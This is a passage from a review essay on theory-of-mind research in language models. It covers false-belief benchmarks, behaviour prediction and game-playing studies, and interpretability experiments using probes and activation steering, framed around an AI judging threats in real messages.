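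Beliefs also change, and most stories ask about a single moment. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, had a language model write conversations in which someone's mind changes at a planned point. For example, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, and then learns from the manager that it needs 24 hours' notice. They put 5,794 multiple-choice questions to six models, all now old: GPT-4o-mini, three Llama 3 models and two from Mistral. Averaged over the models, the results were as follows (guessing would give 25%):

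| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| When did the belief change? | 67.5% |
| What does the person believe now? | 63.9% |
| What does one person wrongly assume about the other? | 44.7% |
| What did the person believe before the change? | 27.7% |

The best model overall, Llama 3.3-70B, answered 40.9% of the questions about earlier beliefs correctly. Llama 3.1-8B got 12.1%, far worse than guessing, presumably because it kept choosing the new belief, which was often among the wrong options. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to recency bias in human memory, but they tested no people, so it is unclear how hard the questions are. If the weakness persists in newer models, it would matter for anyone who wants to know whether a person's wish to die is new or has lasted for months.

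### Why models pass some stories and fail others

Models may have memorised the tests, or at least their plots. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) think that the sudden improvement in newer models probably came from explicit training or engineering for such tasks. They predict that a model trained this way would attribute false beliefs to characters wherever the plot looked familiar, even if the container was transparent and the character could see what was inside.

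Some of the evidence fits the explanation that the models rely on a memorised plot. o1-preview attributed false beliefs too often. In one of the stories that every model failed, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest, without addressing whether he could see the flower. But a memorised plot cannot be the whole explanation, because all four reasoning models got full marks on the story with the phone call, which has the same plot, people and furniture.

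Another possibility is that models rely on statistical associations between words and do not keep track of who knows what. This fits GPT-3.5 fairly well, since Ullman found that its answer depended strongly on whether the character read the label at the end of the story, right before the question. Trott and colleagues used their 41 models to estimate how much of people's behavior such statistics could explain. Both people and models were more likely to name the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", perhaps because writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are wrong. This effect was about as large in people as in the average model, so word statistics could account for it. But whether John was present when the book was moved affected people's answers far more than any model's.

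Word statistics explain less about the reasoning models, which the label mostly did not mislead. Even without reasoning, Claude did not simply follow the label. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes". Claude answered that he would believe the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer and gave a sensible explanation. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the model had the ability but did not reliably reach the right answer, and that reasoning mainly helps it do so. They may be right, but "Why?" is also a hint that the first answer was wrong.

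General reasoning seems to me the best fit for these results. If models solve the stories this way, we would expect them to do well when the text supplies the premises and badly when they have to supply one themselves. The text about the transparent shoe box says that you can see what is inside, and in the phone call Lin tells Adu about the move. In the two stories the models failed, the reader has to realise without help that a man who enters a room will see a flower on top of a suitcase. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) had already changed the transparent-container story step by step in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, and found that models often missed this kind of inference. According to Keller and Eisenmann, many of the errors disappeared once the text stated the inference explicitly.

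Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found components inside Qwen2.5-14B that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components do this for false photographs as well as false beliefs, so at least part of the mechanism the model uses to handle false beliefs is not specific to minds.

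Finally, some of the failures are due to ambiguous questions. Adu enters the room, but the text never says that he looks around, and it adds that he does not know what happened while he was away. A sensible reader might take that as a hint that he is still mistaken. Ullman had ruled out this explanation for GPT-3.5, which still answered the transparent-container question incorrectly when the story said that John looked carefully around the room. GPT-5 got no marks for predicting which way a driver who cannot read will turn at a road sign, although the story does not determine the answer. Ambiguity may also explain why so many people failed Ullman's versions, but it does not justify the answer that Sam would be fooled by a label she had just written herself.

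### What a story leaves out

The original story about Sam is about 50 words long, and almost all of them matter because its writer had already chosen the relevant facts. In the Tennessee case, the school software flagged one sentence, but the teasing that explained it was somewhere else. A high score on stories cannot show that a model would have looked for that context. A model that misses a flower in plain view may well also leave undetected what is missing from a chat log.

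Whoever writes a test story also decides the correct answer. Strachan and colleagues could make Amanda recognise Michael by changing what she says. Nobody can decide what the man parked outside his brother's house intends, and he may not have made up his own mind. The question about the bar is the closest to his case because it contains no information about what Amanda knows. People seldom admitted that they could not tell, so matching their answers would be a poor standard here.

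Wrong answers on these tests also have no consequences beyond the score, and missing a real threat loses one mark, the same as seeing a threat in a joke. On the reworded Sally-Anne stories, o1-preview averaged 68% and GPT-4o 59.5%, but these averages don't show that the models made different kinds of mistakes. One mostly failed to recognize when people were right, and the other when they were wrong. If somebody were going to act on the answers, the kind of mistake would matter more than the 8.5-point difference.

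## Tests of prediction, choice and interaction

In a language model, inferring what a person knows and predicting what she will do can be separate abilities. People who realise that a shopper has not noticed the mould in her crisps easily infer that she will pay for them, but a model may make the first inference without the second. This matters to anyone who wants the model to predict what a user will do next or to choose a reply.

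Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built an early test, *SimpleToM*, from two-sentence stories about everyday situations in which someone lacks a crucial fact. Language models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers approved. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The respondent answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The story doesn't describe what Mary sees or thinks, so the respondent has to infer that she can't see through the can. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

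| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o, reminded of its first answer | | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o, reminded and told to reason step by step | | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that the character was unaware, but it predicted her behaviour no better than chance. It scored 15% on the last question, far below chance, so it must have been judging the characters by facts that only the reader had. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o predicted that a neighbour who saw her would keep away and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it based its argument on the risk of a bite and did not address how the neighbour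 could know about the snake.

The reminder consisted of the first question and the model's own answer to it. *Applying theory of mind* (Gu, 2024) reports a further improvement when the reminder was combined with step-by-step reasoning. So GPT-4o could connect what Mary knew with what she would do when prompted to make the connection. A developer can use this by having a model state what the user knows before making a prediction, but someone then has to guess in advance which piece of knowledge will matter.

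GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in these results. Its low score on the last question may exaggerate the problem, because buying mouldy chips is in one sense a bad choice whether or not Mary knew about the mould. But the question about what she will do is not ambiguous in this way, and GPT-5 answered it wrongly more than a third of the time.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

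All three questions about Mary still ask only for an answer. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the ability to predict what others will do literal theory of mind, and count judgements about the beliefs or feelings behind their actions as part of it. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to the particular agent one is dealing with. They measure the first by how far the predictions differ from what the other agent does, and the second by regret:

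regret = sum over all rounds of (*b* − *r*)

Here *r* is the reward the model earned in a round, and *b* is the reward that the best strategy against this partner would have earned.

Riemer and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. Psychologists can rely on such tests with people, because someone who expects Sally to look in the basket will also act on that expectation when trying to find her. Researchers can't assume that a model will do the same.

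One example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move for 100 rounds. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1. Always playing Paper against Rock therefore earns 1 point a round, while random play earns 0 on average. Random play's regret, the gap between its average score and the best possible one, is 1 point a round. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.971 a round, almost as bad as playing at random. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048. Random play is the safe strategy in game theory because no opponent can exploit it, but it does poorly against an opponent that keeps repeating the same move.

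To test whether the models were discounting their own predictions as unreliable, Riemer and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move before it chose. Its regret was still 0.238, compared with 0.083 for a simple learning program that started with no knowledge of the rewards or the opponent. By contrast, a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 played very well against these opponents, with a regret of 0.074, but predicted only 63.7% of their moves correctly. Its regret rose to 0.906 against opponents that responded to its own previous move.

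*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this separation the knowing-doing gap. Riemer and colleagues go further and call the existing benchmarks "broken". That is too strong for some uses because, as they accept, people sometimes want only an insight from a model and will make the decision themselves. A moderator who reads a model's opinion of a message before deciding what to do needs only good predictions from it, whereas a chatbot answering a suicidal user must also act well on its predictions.

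### The apples and the films

People use the same understanding of beliefs and desires to predict behaviour and to explain it. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, asked whether GPT-4o has a single theory of this kind. They proposed three criteria:

- **Coherence:** the model combines beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way to predict actions.
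- **Abstractness:** it applies the same principles when the setting changes.
- **Consistency:** the mental states it infers from an action are ones from which it would have predicted that action.

A model could meet all three with a theory quite unlike a human one, so this is a more lenient standard than computation-matching.

The first task, ContainerWorld, places a character called Jason in the corner of a room, next to a closed box. A covered basket stands in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong. He likes at least one of the fruits. If he dislikes oranges, believes the box holds only oranges and expects apples in the basket, he should walk to the basket. In most other cases he should stay by the box.

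Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and contents, asked which container a character would open, and compared its predictions with those of six formulas. The formula that combined beliefs, desires and costs matched GPT-4o best. This is fairly weak evidence that GPT-4o's predictions are coherent, because the box was the right prediction in 85% of cases.

MovieWorld moves the same problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, each lasts two hours, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Apples become action, oranges become romance, and the walk becomes a wait. Since every case has a counterpart in ContainerWorld, a model with an abstract theory should give almost the same pattern of answers in both. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship:

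| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| The character's action | 0.48 |
| His beliefs, given his desires and action | 0.78 |
| His desires, given his beliefs and action | 0.18 |
| His beliefs and desires together, given his action | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well. Knowing exactly how GPT-4o inferred which fruit Jason liked would be almost no help in predicting how it would infer his taste in films.

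Muchovej and colleagues tested consistency within one world at a time. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes oranges, it should also predict that he will walk to the basket, given that dislike and the same beliefs about the containers. A strict test required the model's probabilities to match those that follow from its own predictions by Bayes' rule. A lenient test accepted any inferred state from which the model predicted the observed action. GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both worlds.

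However, the two worlds are not quite equivalent. Jason can open a container with both fruits and take only an apple, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance. Some of the mismatch between answers in the two worlds could therefore be sensible, but it is hard to tell how much because Muchovej and colleagues report no human answers to the two tasks. This objection does not affect the consistency test, so their conclusion about GPT-4o is more convincing than it would be if it rested on the correlations alone.

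The study tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November of that year, though the researchers expected other models to do similarly. Repeating it on current reasoning models would show whether the inconsistency has disappeared, as other weaknesses of that generation have. If a model that does very well on the usual benchmarks still had correlations like these, its scores on one kind of situation would be a poor guide to how it interprets people in another. The repeat should also test people, because nobody knows how close to 1 their correlations would come.

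### How deeply to reason about an opponent

Before working out what another person thinks, one has to decide whether to consider their thoughts at all and, if so, how many layers of thoughts about thoughts to consider. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that tests of language models mostly skip this decision, because a question such as "What does Mary think John believes?" reveals the number of layers. They found that GPT-4o could identify the required number almost perfectly for the questions in two difficult benchmarks, so this decision was not what made those benchmarks difficult. In everyday life, someone who considers too few layers may miss a deception, and someone who considers too many may mistake a friend's clumsy attempt to help for a plot.

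Competitive games hide the answer. Suppose that Ann and Ben have both mostly played Rock so far. What Ann should play next depends on how Ben reasons:

| Ben's level | What Ben does | What Ann has to think | Her winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sticks to his habit and plays Rock | "I think he will play Rock" | Paper |
| 1 | Expects Ann to play Rock, so plays Paper | "I think he thinks I will play Rock" | Scissors |
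| 2 | Expects Ann to answer his usual Rock with Paper, so plays Scissors | "I think he thinks I think he will play Rock" | Rock |

Ann wins a round by reasoning exactly one level above Ben. She ties if she reasons at his level and loses if she reasons two levels above it. She can learn his level only by watching him play many rounds.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used this game and another to compare 251 people with 2,099 separate runs of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In rock-paper-scissors, they programmed opponents to play at levels 0, 1 and 2 for 40 rounds each. For the models, they replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because models otherwise tend to favour particular moves.

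GPT-5 won more than people did against every opponent. People did slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better. Sohail and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to the choices to estimate what level each player took the opponent to be in each round. The estimate was clear in a little over half of the rounds. In those rounds, GPT-5 most often reasoned one level above the opponent, whichever opponent it faced, while people did so reliably only against the simplest one. DeepSeek showed a similar pattern to people but won much less.

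In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when the employer does not. The computerised employer adapted to the employee's past choices and to its estimate of what the employee expected. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people, and its choices fitted a formula in which a player considers how their moves affect the employer's expectations. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked almost every time and earned far less.

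GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini earned more when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and GPT-4.1 earned about as much as people did. But only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, so the higher earnings don't show that all three models had begun to anticipate the employer. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so writing down a prediction, even a wrong one, may have helped partly by making the models less likely to repeat the same choice.

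The comparison with people favours the models in some respects, because each prompt listed the last 10 rounds, which people had to remember, and people had only three or four seconds to choose, while the models had no time limit. Also, players who more often reasoned at the right level did not win significantly more. Still, GPT-5 clearly used its opponents' behaviour to choose its moves, which Llama 2 had failed to do against an opponent that never changed its move. The models' failure in Riemer and colleagues' experiment is therefore not a permanent limitation of language models.

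### Changing beliefs by acting

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne test. They told the model what Sally should end up believing, and it had to bring this about by sending people in and out of rooms and moving objects. For example, to give a hotel guest a false belief about where the bedside clock was, it could let her see the clock in the cupboard, send her out and then take the clock away. Harder tasks involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several goals at once.

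Six models and 40 people attempted 600 such tasks, with each person doing 15. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to beat people. Slater and colleagues also turned each task into an ordinary story with questions, so that they could compare answering with acting on the same material. The results for false beliefs were as follows:

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
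|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Ranking these four models by their answers would have put GPT-5 last. It also acted correctly on 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had answered wrongly. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to work as agents may make them better at problems that require action, but they could not explain the result. For the other three models, a wrong answer was some indication that the model would also fail to act correctly.

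GPT-5's success rate typically varied by about five percentage points when the same goals appeared in different settings, while people's varied by about one. Some tasks took place in a hotel or at a wedding reception, and others in a hospital, on a military base or in a government building. The task was also simple in one important way, because the characters went wherever the model sent them without considering why.

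### Noticing what one has missed

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, made the model a player in a game about who knows what. The model reads a description of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers, then learns which player will name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the player answers, the model can tell someone what a container holds, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point, so the model should tell a teammate who missed a swap, but pass if the teammate saw it. If the model's own character left the room early and a teammate stayed, it should ask.

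Ackerman tested 28 models, with and without written reasoning. Without it, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the newest matched people at keeping track of what others knew. In a control experiment, six models without written reasoning were right 99.7% of the time when asked directly what a misinformed teammate believed. But when models had to act differently depending on whether the teammate's belief was true or false, they chose correctly only 64.3% of the time, where chance was 50%. Part of this gap arises because models tend to tell teammates things they already know, which wastes half a point but doesn't necessarily mean that the model has misjudged what the teammate believes. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, the share of correct choices rose to 97.4%.

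The models were worst at recognising their own ignorance. Without written reasoning, none of them did notably better than chance, not even the most recent. Even when Ackerman asked them directly about their own knowledge, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right only 52.5% of the time. With written reasoning, several recent models did as well as the human players, but Ackerman tested only 10 people and recruited them through groups interested in AI alignment.

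A system that reads one flagged sentence from a school chat is like a player who left the room early, because it has to allow for information it may have missed. Ackerman's results suggest that a reasoning model might do this, and that a faster system which outputs only a label probably would not. Both would still need to be tested on real messages, because recognising that a conversation may have an earlier part is much harder than remembering that one has left a room.

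### Real conversations

Few of these experiments use conversations that people had for their own purposes. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz came closer in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, which used recordings of pairs searching a building for coloured boxes. One person walked around while the other gave directions from an incomplete map. Three models and a pair of students read six transcripts (1,142 utterances) and noted what each partner believed and was trying to do. Another pair of annotators did the same with video from the searcher's head camera, and their notes served as the standard.

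The models often added beliefs or goals that the video neither confirmed nor contradicted. The students' notes contained 233 of these, compared with 446 in the notes of Gemma, a small open model, 645 in o3-mini's and 1,510 in Claude Sonnet 4's. A system that looks for threats and makes this kind of error could mistake an idle remark for a plan. However, the students' notes contained more contradictions about the state of the search than any model's.

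These counts are rough because language models also judged the notes against the standard. When Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked one dialogue by hand, 73% to 88% of the errors the judge reported in the models' notes were real, but only 52% of those it reported in the students' notes were. The method is more valuable than the totals because video, unlike stories and chat logs, provides evidence about the speakers that is independent of their words.

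### When there is only one round

GPT-5 played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and saw its opponent's move after each one, so it had 40 chances to learn how the opponent thought. In the case of the man parked outside his brother's house, there is only one chance to predict what he will do and perhaps no feedback, because a company that calls the police may never learn what he would have done otherwise. Officials who have to predict an adversary's next step in a crisis are in much the same position.

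Nobody can calculate the company's regret either. Riemer and colleagues could calculate regret because they knew the rewards and how the opponent would play. They note that the best strategy may be unknowable in more complex interactions, and suggest adding up the rewards instead. That works if the rewards are points, but for the man and his brother, someone would first have to decide how many needless police visits are as bad as one death.

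Ackerman's game does include an option the company needs, that of accepting a small penalty to find out more before acting. A test for the company could let the model ask the man a question, alert a colleague or call the police, and penalise it for choosing a drastic step when a question would have been enough. Even that test would leave out the effect of the question itself. Asking an angry man whether he means to kill his brother may change what he does next, whereas asking a teammate in the game what is in the box doesn't change its contents.

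## Studies of the computation inside the models

A company that has only one chance to judge the man outside his brother's house would want to know how its model produces its answer. Researchers can study this directly because they can record every number the model computes and change any of them.

Keller and Eisenmann explain that a model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, where components called attention heads bring in information from elsewhere in the text. For example, the list for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

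### Reading the activity and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to read off information. An early study, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), used probes to read the beliefs of characters in stories. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. A statement follows, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", which is false, though Noor believes it if she missed the swap.

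Zhu and colleagues gave such texts to Mistral-7B, a small open model. For each attention head, they took the output *x* at the last token and fitted the formula

probability that the statement is true according to Noor = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where the probe learns *w* and *b* from labelled examples, and σ turns any number into a probability. They trained another set of probes to read whether the statement was true in fact. Many heads revealed the facts. Most did no better than chance on the character's belief, but for a group of heads in the middle layers the probes were over 80% accurate on stories held back from training. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that takes video.

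A probe can't show that the model uses the information. A mechanic may be able to judge a car's speed from the sound of its engine, but muffling the sound would not slow the car. To find out whether the information matters, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes. Zhu and colleagues did this by pushing the outputs of the most informative heads in a chosen direction while the model answered questions about what characters believed:

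| Direction of the push | Mistral: true beliefs | Mistral: false beliefs | Mistral: both versions right | DeepSeek: true beliefs | DeepSeek: false beliefs | DeepSeek: both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| "True according to the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| "False in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
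| "True according to the character, false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Pushing Mistral along the direction that the probes had used to read the character's belief made almost no difference. Pushing it towards "false in fact" raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 33% to 49%, and pushing it along a direction that combined the two raised it to 66%, though both of these pushes made it less accurate on true beliefs. The combined direction raised DeepSeek's accuracy on false beliefs by 27 percentage points, but the model got both versions of a story right hardly more often than before. The push seems mainly to have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that people are mistaken.

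*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives a clearer example of how a probe can mislead. The researchers told models that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the colour words always identified whether a colour came from the clause about Anna or the clause about reality. But when the researchers replaced the part of the activity at those words that controls the answer, answers about Anna's belief and about reality changed almost equally. The model instead selected between belief and reality at the end of the question. Deleting the component that selects Anna's belief there cut OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on her belief from 96% to zero, while deleting a random component of the same size left it intact.

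### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps between the story and the answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model proceeds roughly as follows:

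1. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup together with the mark for the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their marks to retrieve the mark for the second drink.
4. It uses that mark to go back to the word "coffee", and answers with it.

The best evidence for these steps is a wrong answer the model gave in an experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They ran the model on another story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and copied the activity at the last token into the run on the original story. When they copied it from a late layer, the model answered "tea". When they copied it from an earlier layer, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the activity at the earlier layer means "the first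 drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer. Memorising a familiar plot would not alone explain this answer.

If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model adds another marker at that sentence and uses it to retrieve information about her. Because there were only two characters, the experiment could not show exactly what information the model retrieved.

The method found in stories about two people is systematic, but much of it is the general tracking of who goes with what that a model needs for any text about several people and things. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how models answer questions such as who loves pie, given that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie. When the text contains only two or three such groups of linked words, models can reliably find the answer by the order in which the groups appear. With 20 groups, order accounted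 for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour in the middle of the list, and models also relied on the words themselves and on direct pointers to the answer. The method found in two-person stories may therefore not be the main one a model uses in a busy group chat.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues examined whether models have machinery specifically for beliefs. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B and repeated some of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B. Their prompts came in three matched versions, each about a record that either goes out of date or does not:

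| Version | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. Once she is out of sight, Bob drives it to Juniper Lane. She would look on Elm Avenue. | Alice watches Bob move the truck. She would look on Juniper Lane. |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it. The photo shows Elm Avenue. | Someone photographs the truck after Bob moves it. The photo shows Juniper Lane. |
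| Python code | *b* is a copy of the list *a*. The program changes an item in *a*, and *b* keeps the old item. | *b* is another name for the list *a*. The program changes an item in *a*, and *b* shows the new one. |

Changing a false belief to a true one normally changes the correct answer too, so an attention head that responds to the change might be tracking either. Sahin and colleagues separated the two by also swapping the streets. For example, Alice misses a move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in one story and watches a move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the other. The correct answer is Elm Avenue in both. If a head carries only the answer, copying its output from the second story into the first should change nothing. If it carries the information that Alice is up to date, copying its output should make the model more likely to answer Juniper Lane. Other pairs of stories changed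 only the answer, or both the answer and whether the information was out of date.

They did this for each of Qwen's 1,920 heads. The heads that tracked whether the record differed from the present state of the world were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, while those that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. In the belief stories, only five heads belonged to both groups. The sum of the two separate changes' effects predicted the effects of making both changes at once, with a correlation of 0.98.

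Largely the same heads tracked out-of-date records in all three versions. The pattern of effects across heads for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. To test whether the signals were interchangeable, Sahin and colleagues took 22 of the heads that tracked false beliefs and pushed their outputs in directions measured on each kind of prompt. On belief questions, the photograph direction shifted the model's preference between the two answers slightly more than the belief direction did, and the code direction shifted it 75% as much as the belief direction. The belief direction transferred less well to the other questions. It had 68% of the photograph direction's effect on photograph questions and 36% of the code direction's effect on code questions. The signals therefore overlap considerably but are not identical.

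In these stories the outdated place always comes first, so the heads might be tracking order. The Python prompts help rule this out, because the researchers could keep the answer in the same position while changing whether the list was out of date. Copying the heads' outputs still had about 90% to 99% of its usual effect.

How the signal leads to the answer is less certain. When Sahin and colleagues removed the signal from the activity just before the later heads retrieve an answer, those heads attended more to the truck's present location than to its old one. The model still answered 94% of the false-belief questions correctly, compared with 97% before, so it must have other ways to reach the answer, at least by that stage. Adding the signal to true-belief prompts had a larger effect, reducing accuracy from 93% to 64%.

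### Whether general machinery is enough

The same contrast between beliefs and photographs gives a different result in people. Sahin and colleagues note that a brain region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs. Neuroscientists have usually taken this as evidence that the brain has specialised machinery for reasoning about minds, though some dispute this.

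Two groups applied the brain researchers' method to language models. They looked for the units most active on theory-of-mind stories compared with control stories, then switched those units off. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, found that this harmed theory of mind in 11 models no more than switching off random units did, and less than switching off units selected with arithmetic problems. But they used only 10 stories of each kind. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used a much larger set with 20 models and found units that mattered for theory of mind and for understanding implied meanings. Switching off those units harmed the tracking of ordinary objects to a similar extent, which again suggests shared mechanisms.

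The best evidence for specialisation comes from a very small model, Pythia-1B. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, used an automated research system to study how it answers questions such as where James thinks the World Cup final is, after telling it that he has the wrong place. Switching off a single attention head cut accuracy on what people believed from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 71%. This shows that the model processes beliefs and facts partly separately, but the questions did not test whether it also separates beliefs from photographs or fiction. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, compared beliefs with fiction, the past and hypothetical situations in three models of about three billion parameters. A component that they had trained to control answers about one of these also controlled answers about the others, and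 the results for beliefs were not distinctive.

A model's conclusions about people can still be sound if the process behind them isn't specific to beliefs. When a friend has missed an announcement, a model needs to recognise that her information is out of date, even if it would use the same process for an old timetable. A general process may even be more dependable than one tied to stories about Sally and Anne. Sahin and colleagues reasonably take the Python result as evidence against simple memorisation of such stories, though they can't rule out a very abstract template. They also accept that their experiments may have missed belief-specific mechanisms.

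A model that treated a belief as a stored picture would make mistakes, because people draw conclusions, hear rumours, forget things and change their minds without seeing anything new. Suppose Alice knows that Bob moves his truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane every evening. A photograph taken in the morning will still show the truck on Elm Avenue that night, but Alice will go to Juniper Lane. Sahin and colleagues gave each belief at most one update, and did not test cases such as a character seeing an object move and then hearing, wrongly, that it is back in its old place. The most useful next test would use stories in which the belief and the photograph should lead to different answers.

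Intentions are even further from what these experiments covered, and Sahin and colleagues say that their results do not address how models infer intentions or desires. If the man with the car thinks his brother still has it when the brother has already returned it, his belief is out of date, and the heads they found might register the mismatch. But whether he means to kill his brother is not a question about whether a belief is out of date.

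### What a company could do with such findings

This research is currently most useful for deciding what to test. Because models partly look things up by the order in which they were mentioned, the company could try long conversations in which several people make similar remarks. If the company knew that its model handled beliefs and photographs alike, it could write cases in which people guess correctly about things they have not seen. Any failures would be useful warnings, and a good score would mean more than one on familiar stories.

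The company might also want to monitor the model's internal activity while it assesses real messages. Prakash and colleagues hope that internal signs of theory of mind could help to detect deception, which a model's output may not reveal. But a probe measures the model's assessment of the man, which may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues could label their examples because they knew what Noor had seen. To test a probe that detects violent intent, the company would need many real cases in which it had established what people intended. It would need the same cases to test the model's ordinary answers.

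Repairing a model by changing its activity is riskier. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, strengthening the appropriate heads raised Pythia-1B's overall accuracy by about nine percentage points and made few correct answers wrong. The gain was only 3.5 points in a model nearly three times as large. As the Mistral results show, a change that helps a model recognise false beliefs can make it worse at recognising true ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models' internal representations of other people's beliefs vary with changes to the prompt that should not matter, while their representations of the facts are fairly stable. A correction that works with one wording might therefore fail with another.

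Most of these experiments used small models because researchers need access to a model's internal numbers, which the developers of the leading commercial systems do not release. Those developers could run the same experiments on their own systems. Prakash and colleagues repeated their work on a model with 405 billion parameters, so size is not an absolute barrier. But they analysed only 80 examples, all of which the model had answered correctly. This is a sensible way to find out how a method works, but it reveals little about what happens when the model misjudges someone.

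Short stories with one-word answers are also much easier to analyse than real conversations. Sahin and colleagues changed the model's activity at the end of the prompt, just before it answered. A reasoning model may write several pages before answering and return to the same person many times, and each page becomes part of its input. To learn how such a model reached its view of the man, researchers would have to follow the computation through all those pages as well as his messages.

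## Why irreversible errors call for stronger evidence

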